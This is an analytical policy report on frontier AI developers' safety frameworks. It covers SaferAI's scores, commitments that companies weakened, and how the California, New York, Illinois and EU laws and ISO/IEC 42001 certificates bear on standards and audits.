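| Best score on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The last row shows that a hypothetical company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This makes it harder for a developer to call stronger commitments impractical, because a competitor has usually made them already. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company other than the five that SaferAI counts as having the most capable models (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). G42, from the United Arab Emirates, promised an outside audit every year and had a dedicated risk committee of senior managers. Naver, from South Korea, would test its models again every three months, or sooner if their performance rose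 sixfold. Nvidia planned regular safety drills.

The researchers raise a less flattering explanation for this. A company whose models are some way behind the most capable may find it easy to promise strict safeguards because it doesn't expect to need them soon.

The gap between the median and the best available provisions is widest in governance, at 55 percentage points, and narrowest in analysis and evaluation, at 22. Developers can copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and airlines have long had, but nobody has an established way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. The researchers therefore suspect that companies are failing to adopt known governance practices, while the practices needed for risk analysis may not exist yet. If so, a regulator could reasonably demand quick improvement in governance but would have to allow more time for the rest.

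### Where the frameworks are weakest

Nine of the twelve companies score 0% on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and the other three score no more than 10%. OpenAI did better in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, where it set up a workstream for finding new categories of risk and admitted that its existing list was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

The scores for unknown risks are a little harsher than the frameworks deserve, because they leave out relevant work that is scored elsewhere. Meta's workshops, where experts look for new threats, earn 50% under a separate criterion on monitoring, and Meta gets 75% for its plans to use the findings.

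Meta scores highest on risk tolerance, at 22%, because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. xAI set a severity threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but had no equivalent for loss of control. No company combines a severity with a probability. Almost none describes how it would set a tolerance, for instance by asking the public or an outside body, or by explaining why its limit differs from other industries' limits.

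Safeguards have the same problem. No company commits to a measurable level of protection against misuse, such as blocking more than 99% of attempts to trick the model into answering dangerous requests. The median score on safeguards against loss of control is 6%, because the frameworks mostly describe research that the companies hope will work.

In governance, seven companies score 0% on internal audit, including OpenAI and Meta. Microsoft scores highest, at 50%, for placing its framework under the company's "independent internal audit", though it is unclear whether the auditors look at AI risks or only at whether staff followed procedure. Only Anthropic describes a senior risk officer in any detail. None of the twelve companies promises to let outside testers report their findings without interference, which is surprising because such a promise takes little effort and does not depend on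 any unsolved science.

The frameworks do better on who decides whether a model may go ahead, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50% for their rules on this. They are also fairly specific about protecting models from theft, where companies can draw on ordinary cybersecurity. Amazon scores 74% on theft protection, while no company scores above 40% on safeguards against misuse.

### Commitments that became weaker

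Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, and both lost points. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside testers attack its safeguards. By August, it had replaced this commitment with a statement that it "may" give outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. It had also changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases to "we may notify".

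xAI's draft framework included specific thresholds for hacking ability. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which scored above those thresholds on hacking tests. The final framework, published the following month, omitted the thresholds.

Google DeepMind's changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 were less dramatic, but they follow a pattern:

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the argument that a model is safe | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
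| Threshold for speeding up AI research | Faster than 2020–2024 rates, with doubling as an example | Faster than "historical rates" |
| Monitoring after release | Lists what to monitor, including incidents of misuse and further test results | "post-market monitoring" |
| Who reviews decisions | Names three internal councils | "appropriate governance function" |

Each of the later wordings is harder to violate. A developer that doubled its rate of research would clearly have crossed the old threshold, but could argue at length about whether it had crossed the new one. Google also added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covers over the same period, so it did not only weaken its commitments.

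Some of these revisions may reflect what the companies had learned, and their internal practices may not have changed. The researchers object that outsiders can't tell, because neither company explained the changes in a log. In February 2026, Anthropic did explain why it was dropping its promise to pause on its own, so outsiders can judge its reasoning. According to GovAI, its main argument was that the level of catastrophic risk depends on every leading developer, and that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework now commits the company to publishing a log of material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. Such a log would have exposed most of the edits in the table.

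### How much weight the scores can bear

A high score shows only that a company wrote something down. xAI committed in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports them. Conversely, a cautious company with a short framework would score badly. The researchers accept this but argue that companies should document their safety practices publicly anyway.

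The scores also measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. Burwell, the invented developer that will accept up to a 50% chance of a million deaths, would score very well on the criterion for stating a tolerance as a probability and a severity. None of the twelve real companies scores above 10% on that criterion.

SaferAI took its criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, which three of the study's six authors had helped to write. The low marks therefore show that the developers' frameworks differ from what SaferAI recommends. SaferAI did not score them against ISO 31000 or the NIST framework, so the marks don't show how far the developers' frameworks are from either.

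Cohere came last, with 8%, yet it rates potential harms by likelihood and severity on a scale from low to very high. This is closer to how ISO and NIST define risk than the capability thresholds used by the top-ranked developers. Nvidia also considers likelihood and severity, multiplying them together with a third factor for how easily people can observe the risk. Ziosi and colleagues, who did use ISO documents, also found that developers say too little about likelihood. This gives SaferAI's finding on risk tolerance some support from a different benchmark, though Campos worked on both studies.

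SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for each score. But even if the scoring is fair, a company advised by the people who wrote the scoring criteria has an advantage.

The ranking also depends on the weights. If governance did not count, OpenAI would lead Anthropic 33% to 29%, and G42 would drop from third place to fifth. The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in the published ranking is too small to be meaningful, because scorers had to choose between "partially addressed", worth 25%, and "moderately addressed", worth 50%. Two researchers checked all the scores for consistency, which probably removed careless errors, but they reviewed their colleagues' scores rather than scoring the frameworks again themselves.

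The researchers describe their benchmark as aspirational, and they didn't score an airline or a nuclear operator on the same criteria. A well-run company in either industry might get 95% or 60%, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't show how its safety compares with that of companies in those industries.

Only the findings that don't depend on weights or fine judgements withstand these criticisms. Anyone with the twelve documents can check that none contains a probability of catastrophe that the company would accept or a promise not to interfere with outside testers' reports.

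### Newer frameworks and newer scores

Several of the documents that SaferAI scored are now out of date. The table shows the versions that Future of Life Institute (2025) listed in November 2025 and what has happened since. It also gives the grades for safety frameworks from the 2025 and 2026 editions of the institute's *AI Safety Index*.

| Developer | Version in November 2025 | Since then | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
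|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Rewritten in February 2026; version 3.4 took effect on 8 July | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | Frontier Governance Framework added in May 2026 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Version 3.1 in April 2026 | C+ | C |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April 2026 | D+ | C- |
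| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | A fuller framework, according to the 2026 index | D+ | D |

SaferAI gave Anthropic 34% for version 2.2 of its policy, which has since been replaced. The new version would probably lose points on halting development, where the promise to pause had earned 50%, and might gain some for Anthropic's published Risk Reports. Google scored 12% for governance before it added a governance section to its framework, and Meta's scores are for a framework it has since replaced.

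The Future of Life Institute's grades come from a panel of seven experts in AI safety and governance, who used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Each expert graded the subjects in their own field from A to F, without fixed weights, and the institute averaged the results. The institute took its four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also shared its evidence, but the panel did its own grading. Because the panel used much the same evidence as SaferAI, the index does not independently confirm SaferAI's assessment.

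Some of its grades are hard to interpret. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- for safety frameworks, although neither has published one. The institute explains that these ratings, and DeepSeek's F, largely reflect Chinese regulation. A regulator could not use such grades to judge whether a company's framework matches a standard, because they mix the company's own commitments with the laws of its country.

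Oddly, Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B- in the same period that the company dropped its promise to pause alone. The index criticises Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening such pledges, and quotes reviewers who thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel evidently found enough elsewhere in Anthropic's new policy to outweigh the loss, but readers can't see how it reached that judgement because there are no fixed weights and individual grades are confidential.

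The institute's recommendations are more useful than its letter grades. It asks OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and Google to specify which internal body can stop a deployment without the executives' agreement. It finds that xAI has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision, which makes the thresholds optional in practice. It also asks the four highest-ranked companies for measurable or quantitative thresholds, which SaferAI had also found lacking in the older documents.

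Other scorecards differ more. AI Lab Watch, run by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI scored Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch also counts what companies do beyond their frameworks, such as safety research. Meta's framework was relatively explicit about threats and monitoring, so Meta scored better on the document alone.

### The case for flexible wording

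Developers have reasons for writing "may" and "as appropriate", and Anthropic has explained its reasons most openly. The company argues in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* that safety practices are at an early stage and that developers are still working out which ones are best. When it announced its compliance framework, it warned against locking in "specific technical approaches that may not make sense over time", and called for "flexible, lightweight requirements" that could change as people come to agree on good practice.

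The argument against strict promises is a serious one. A developer that promised in 2023 to use a particular filter might now have to maintain it even though it is useless and its engineers have something better. Strict promises can also distort judgement, since staff who know that a certain test result will stop a launch have a reason to interpret the result generously. The Frontier Model Forum points out that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Companies also have a legal motive to avoid precise promises, though they mention it less. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a precise promise now carries more financial risk than a vague one.

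*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* distinguishes two uses of a framework. A company can use it to develop its own methods, and loose wording may suit that purpose well. Outsiders can also use it to hold the company to account, but loose wording is a defect for that purpose because they can't predict what the company will do or show afterwards that it broke a commitment. Current frameworks are better suited to developing methods, though legislators increasingly rely on them for accountability.

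That answer is partly right, but scientific uncertainty is a much stronger reason to stay flexible about methods than about whether to act at all. Google did not need to know what future monitoring would reveal before promising to update its safety arguments in response, and xAI did not need better science to keep its promise to notify the police.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is more definite about internal reviews than about outside input. Besides reviewing the framework every year, OpenAI commits to considering every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. But it says only that it "may solicit" outside input, which "may include" independent testing when a model approaches a new risk tier. Scientific uncertainty cannot explain the difference, because hiring an outside tester does not depend on any unsolved problem. OpenAI could commit to independent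 testing and leave the choice of tester and method open.

Competition justifies making a promise to pause conditional, but the conditions should be specific. A developer could commit to pausing if named competitors did the same and an agreed body confirmed that they had. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development together, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that these proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

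Vague wording also undermines a proposal that Anthropic itself supports, to make it illegal for a developer to lie about complying with its framework. Such a law works only if the framework is specific enough that a claim of compliance can be false. For example, a company that wrote "we may commission outside tests" could commission none and still truthfully say it had complied.

SaferAI's researchers accept that the public has less need for firm promises if an independent auditor can see what a company actually did, and some of their 65 criteria give credit for such audits. Of the twelve companies they scored, only G42 and Anthropic had firmly committed to outside reviews of whether they followed their frameworks.

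## What the law requires developers to say and do about standards

Until recently, a developer that wrote vaguely about standards risked little more than a low score from researchers. Several laws now attach consequences to what developers write, but not all in the same way. A law can connect a company to a standard by at least four techniques. Suppose that a recognised body has published a standard on lifeguards, and that the town council with the outdoor pool has to decide what to do about it:

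- Under a *duty to describe*, the council must publish an account of how it approaches lifeguard standards.
- Under a *duty to conform*, the council must do what the standard requires, and breaks the law if it does not.
- Under a *safe harbour*, the council may ignore the standard, but has a defence if it followed the standard and someone sues over an accident.
- Under a *presumption of conformity*, the council has a legal duty to keep swimmers safe. If it follows the standard, inspectors must assume that it has met that duty unless they have evidence to the contrary.

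California, New York and Illinois require developers to describe their approach to standards. The European Union imposes its own safety duties and presumes that developers meet them if they follow harmonised standards. Texas and Colorado have written safe harbours tied to recognised standards. None of these laws requires the developers of the most capable models to conform to a NIST or ISO standard, although some summaries suggest otherwise.

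### California's duty to describe

The central provision of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) is section 22757.12(a), which applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. The first is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The others include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and cybersecurity.

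The act requires developers to describe their approach to standards. It does not list acceptable standards, set a minimum number, or require a crosswalk or certificate. A developer that had read all 72 NIST subcategories and adopted three could meet the wording, as could one that had adopted them all.

It is less clear whether a developer could write that it incorporates no standards at all. The wording seems to imply that it incorporates some. But the same list includes "using third parties" to assess risks, and outside assessment is optional in California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, records that legislators added a duty to retain an outside evaluator in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. If a developer can describe its approach to "using third parties" without using any, it can probably do the same with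 standards. A judge might still object to a bare statement that a developer incorporates none, because courts must interpret the act liberally in light of its purposes, and the Legislature found that some developers' reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient.

Several summaries make the duty sound much stronger than it is. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* says frameworks "must show alignment with national and international standards". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also says a framework must document a developer's "alignment" with standards. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) says the similar Illinois law requires developers to explain their "compliance with industry safety standards". Neither state's provision on standards contains the word "alignment" or "compliance". A customer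 relying on one of these summaries might assume that every framework published under the law matches a recognised standard, when its developer may only have described how it thinks about standards.

The California act also mentions standards in a part about its scope. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update definitions such as "frontier model" to reflect, among other things, widely accepted standards. Such updates could change which companies the act covers, but not what they must write about standards.

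### What gives the description force

The duty to describe would have little effect without the duty to comply with one's own framework. The state does not require developers to conform to the NIST subcategories, but a developer that writes "we determine and document our risk tolerance, as Map 1.5 describes" in its framework has made that subcategory a legal obligation for itself.

A developer can also drop a commitment before breaking it. If this materially changes its framework, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. People would therefore notice the change, but the act contains no test of whether the justification is good.

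The act also bans materially false or misleading statements by any frontier developer about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and by large developers about following their frameworks. A claim on a website or in an interview could break the ban, as could one in the framework itself. Carrick, the invented developer, has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers only its business products. Advertising the certificate on a page about the dangers of training new models would be risky, because readers could easily assume it covers the training.

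The law makes an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed that the company's framework followed ISO 31000, but had never asked anyone to check, might meet the first condition but not the second. The exception applies only to statements, so it does not cover a developer that breaks its own framework through an honest mistake.

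A large developer that violates these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a false sentence on ten web pages might be one violation or ten. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company it could apply to, which would have revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

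Violations may be harder to detect than to punish. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the Attorney General dependent on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The act does bar developers from retaliating against employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents who report a violation to the Attorney General, if they have reasonable cause to believe it occurred. These employees are also among the most likely to know whether the company uses the standards it cites.

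The group's more basic objection is that the law does not say what level of protection is sufficient. It argues that a company could publish a framework amounting to "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". That probably goes too far, since the act defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and a statement that a company has no protocols would be unlikely to qualify. But the objection holds for a framework like Burwell's, which has protocols and a risk tolerance that would permit an even chance of a million deaths, because nothing in the California act would let the Attorney General challenge that tolerance.

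Legislators had reasons to require developers only to describe their approach to standards. The governor had vetoed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. A duty to describe also avoids fixing an immature standard in law, and it produces public documents that researchers can compare. The Legislature intended it to build evidence for later rules. The wording is sensible for those purposes, but it is a poor basis for concluding that a framework published under the act matches any standard.

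### What federal rules can replace

California lets developers meet its incident-reporting requirements by following designated federal rules. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares its intention to follow the designated document counts as complying with the state's section on incident reporting to the extent that it meets the federal requirements, and violates California law if it fails to meet them.

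This route covers only incident reporting. The framework duty is in a different section, so a developer could not use the route to avoid describing its approach to standards, whatever NIST published on the subject. Brookings describes the route much more broadly, as accepting compliance with "comparable federal standards, like those in the EU AI Act". But the EU AI Act is not federal law, and the act that creates this route has no provision for accepting European law.

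The act does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a federal statute could displace all of it. According to CSIS, the White House created a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 it recommended that Congress override burdensome ones.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the first version of the state's law in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the entire text. It removed the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as well as the penalties of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Summaries of the law from 2025 are therefore out of date.

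The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects as in California. "Handles" sounds closer to actual practice than California's "approaches", and the state could cite "in detail" to challenge a developer that wrote only one vague sentence. The act doesn't name a standard either.

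New York has also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to carry out the law. The office can make rules, and it may consider additional publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. This rulemaking power could matter more than the difference in wording. The office could, for example, try to require developers to name the version of each standard they use, list the provisions they have adopted and explain why they left out the others. A developer might argue that such a rule goes beyond the act, but its case would be weak, because the rule would only specify what "in detail" means. California gives no agency a comparable power over frameworks.

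Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. On standards, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's wording almost exactly, but it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Its federal route is wider than California's, because a developer that follows a designated federal document counts as complying with "this Act", not just one section. The document must match the state's requirements on incident reporting, aim to reduce catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways, and require equivalent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* interprets the compliance provision more narrowly, as covering only the state requirements that correspond to the federal ones.

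| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" incorporating standards | "In detail", how it "handles" incorporating them | As in California |
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | As in New York |
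| Who can sue for it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| What designated federal rules can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Possibly all the duties in the act |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, since developers release their models in all three states. If so, New York's wording may matter most, because a company that publishes one framework for the whole country will have to make its passage on standards detailed enough for New York. But all three laws state that their duties add to those under other laws, so complying with the three laws does not protect a developer from, say, a negligence claim.

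### The European Union's route

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to test the model, assess and reduce such risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer that does too little to meet these duties breaks the law, however well it describes its approach. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as examples of the harms covered.

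Article 55 is short, and for now the main guide to satisfying it is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that developers may rely on the Code to demonstrate that they meet their duties under the act. The Code's safety and security chapter commits them to have a safety framework and to set criteria in advance for judging whether a systemic risk is acceptable. They must justify those criteria and use them to decide whether to go ahead with a model. This is close to what ISO calls risk evaluation. As with the NIST and ISO documents, though, the developer proposes the limit on acceptable risk.

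The Code has stricter requirements on responsibilities than the American laws. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, analyses the relevant commitment. A developer must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. It must describe this assignment in its framework, give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The publication links these measures to good practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist for assigning responsibilities.

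ISO 31000 recommends similar measures on accountability and resources. A developer that signs the Code therefore commits to some of what a risk-management standard recommends, without having to mention one. Whether a framework assigns the four responsibilities is a yes-or-no question, so an outsider can check it more easily than a claim of alignment with a standard.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, objecting that the Code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. A developer that refuses to sign must still meet Article 55 and show the Commission that it has another adequate way of doing so.

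Developers can gain a presumption of conformity by following a harmonised standard, or common specifications that the Commission may adopt if suitable standards are lacking, but not by following the Code. Under Article 40, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, a harmonised standard creates the presumption only if the EU has published a reference to it in the Official Journal and the model conforms to it. The presumption extends only to the duties that the standard covers. If a harmonised standard covered testing but not security, a developer that followed it would still have to prove that its security was adequate.

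No such standard exists for the systemic risks of general-purpose models. MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission has delayed work on standards for these models to test the Code first. The standards that CEN and CENELEC are now writing are for high-risk systems. Even those will not create a presumption of conformity immediately, because the Commission will first review whether to publish references to them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They are also less urgent now that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

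Therefore, neither an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate nor a crosswalk to the NIST framework creates a presumption that a developer meets Article 55. A developer could offer either as evidence to the regulator, but the regulator does not have to accept it.

### How the AI Office can enforce its rules

The regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

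The AI Office intends to start with technical discussions with developers, not fines. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these discussions the office's "first tool of choice" and says it plans to use its formal powers where they are not enough. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the office, infers from the requests that the office expects a company either to have signed the Code or to be meeting the contents of its chapters in another way. If that is right, the office is starting to use the Code to assess even companies that rejected it.

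*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how each had changed its risk assessment and safety practices in response. A published framework cannot show what a company did after an incident.

The main doubt is whether the office has enough people to check the answers often. It has the legal power to do so, unlike California's Attorney General, who has no right under SB 53 to demand a model for testing. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties still rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to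 build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results.

### State laws that reward following NIST

Safe harbours give companies a more direct reason to use a standard. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk-management framework. Colorado's 2024 AI act, as passed, offered a similar defence to a company that found and corrected a violation while complying with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Colorado's legislators later postponed the act to June 2026 and debated replacing it, so the 2024 text may not be the law in force.

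Neither law was written to address catastrophic risk. Colorado's original act dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The Texas act bans developing or deploying AI with certain intentions, such as to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. A developer whose model helped a stranger build a biological weapon would normally have had no such intention, so it would not have broken the Texas act and would not need the safe harbour.

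The Federal Trade Commission's point that nobody can really comply with a framework that has no specific requirements also applies to these laws. To decide whether a company "substantially complies" with the Generative AI Profile, a Texas court would have to decide how much of the profile the company must have used, with little guidance from the text itself. If the court were lenient, companies could qualify for the defence with paperwork. If it were strict, they could not know in advance whether they qualified, so they would have less incentive to follow the standard.

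A safe harbour for catastrophic risk would need a standard that a company can clearly fail. The Illinois federal route comes closer to this. The federal document must contain requirements equivalent to the state's, and a developer that chooses this route and doesn't meet them violates the state's act.

### A developer that "considers" NIST guidance

Suppose all of these laws apply to Ellery, another invented developer. Ellery's framework deals properly with thresholds, safeguards and the other required subjects. Its only sentence on standards is "Ellery considers guidance from NIST." Every spring an employee reads NIST's latest publications, but nothing changes as a result.

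California's Attorney General would do best to argue first that Ellery has failed to publish a compliant framework. The framework must describe Ellery's approach to national standards, international standards and industry best practices, but the sentence covers only a national body. Ellery could easily fix this by adding that it also considers ISO standards and industry guidance.

After that, the case would be weak. The Attorney General could argue that "considers" does not describe *how* Ellery approaches anything. Ellery would answer that its approach is to read the guidance and decide whether to use it. Someone does consider the guidance, so Ellery has kept to its framework and its statement is true. The sentence might mislead readers into thinking NIST influenced the framework, but it would be hard to prove this was material.

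If nobody at Ellery has ever opened a NIST document, however, Ellery would have made a false statement and failed to comply with its own framework. The failure to comply is probably the easier charge to bring, because the act does not require the state to show that the failure was material, and good faith is no defence. The Attorney General would still need a witness or internal records. Each violation could cost Ellery up to $1 million.

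In New York, from January 2027, even the expanded sentence would be hard to defend as a description "in detail", and the state's new office could make rules that settled the question. In Illinois, from 2028, the state's arguments would be much the same as in California, but an auditor with access to Ellery's files could find out whether anyone had read the standards.

The AI Office would have little interest in Ellery's sentence about NIST. Regardless of what it said, the Office could ask Ellery how it assesses systemic risks, test the model and order changes. Ellery could comply with Article 55 without mentioning NIST if it managed those risks well, and replacing the sentence with a 72-row crosswalk would not make up for managing them badly.

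In Texas, considering NIST guidance is not substantial compliance with it, so the sentence would not give Ellery a defence. That would matter only if Ellery faced a claim under the Texas act. Likewise, a Colorado defence on the 2024 terms would matter only if Ellery faced a claim under the Colorado act.

Ellery could instead write that it applies Map 1.5, Measure 2.6 and Manage 1.1 of the NIST framework, version 1.0. All three states could then enforce that promise, so Ellery's lawyers would probably advise against making it.

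## What certificates and audits can show

If Ellery promised to apply Map 1.5, someone would have to examine its internal practices to find out whether it had kept that promise. Certifiers already inspect how companies manage AI, and several large AI developers hold certificates. Audits of safety frameworks are much less developed. In both cases the public sees a conclusion but little of the evidence, so it needs to know what the auditor examined and how thoroughly.

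### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Carrick, the invented developer whose certificate covers only its business products, would have started by choosing the scope. According to *Volume IX · ISO/IEC 42001:2023 · Edition 2026.1* (2026), an online guide to the standard, a company has to decide which AI systems the management system covers, which stages of their life it covers (development, deployment, monitoring, retirement), and what role the company plays for each system, such as supplying it or using someone else's. Most organisations lack a good enough inventory of their AI systems to answer these questions, so the exercise often turns up AI that managers did not know about.

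Carrick then writes its statement of applicability, the record of which controls it has adopted or left out. Companies usually keep this document confidential, so customers cannot see how one certified company's controls differ from another's.

The certifier audits in two stages. In stage 1, its auditors read the scope, the policy, the risk criteria, the statement of applicability and the results of Carrick's internal audit, and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they look for evidence that people do what the documents describe. If Carrick's procedure calls for an impact assessment of every new product, they ask to see some of these assessments and talk to the people who wrote them. A serious failure, such as having no internal audit at all, blocks the certificate until Carrick corrects it. For a minor failure, the certifier normally accepts a plan to correct it.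 Someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.

A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier comes back at least once a year for a surveillance visit, which covers only part of the system, and does a fuller audit before the certificate expires.

Anyone can issue a certificate, so certifiers need checking too. An accreditation body, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States, assesses whether certifiers are competent and impartial, using ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifiers of management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems, such as what their auditors must know. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* says ISO/IEC 42006 ensures that certificates from different accredited certifiers mean the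 same thing. That can be true only of the certifiers' competence and procedure, because certificates with different scopes mean different things even if the same certifier issued them.

### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, a certifier accredited by ANAB. The claim is better than many claims of certification because the issuer and accreditor are both named. Schellman issued the certificate about six months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so the certifier could not have followed the published version of that standard. On the usual three-year cycle, the certificate is due for renewal around the start of 2028.

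The certificate's scope is harder to establish. The announcement does not state it and refers readers to the certificate on Anthropic's Trust Center. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) describes the standard but does not give the scope either. Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its credentials on a help page about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its programming interface. This suggests that the certificate covers products sold to businesses, as Carrick's does, but the page does not define the scope, and the certificate might also cover how Anthropic trains its models. Anyone who wants to rely on the certificate as evidence about catastrophic risk would need to read it and check whether the scope includes training and internal use. Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* lets anyone search for valid certificates by company name.

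An ISO/IEC 42001 audit compares a management system with the standard's requirements. The auditors do not judge whether Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons is in the right place, and they have no duty to check that the company kept every promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic presents its certification as "independent validation of our risk frameworks" on a page that also describes that policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework, so a reader could easily conclude that the auditor, Schellman, had validated those two documents.

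Amazon is clearer about scope. AWS, its cloud division, announced in November 2024 that its certificate covers Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. A year later, AWS passed its first surveillance audit with no findings. Bedrock gives customers access to large AI models, so it is somewhat relevant to misuse. Textract, which reads scanned documents, and Transcribe, which turns speech into text, are unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. The announced scope does not include the training of Amazon's own most capable models. *Volume IX* also names Microsoft among the AI suppliers with a certificate.

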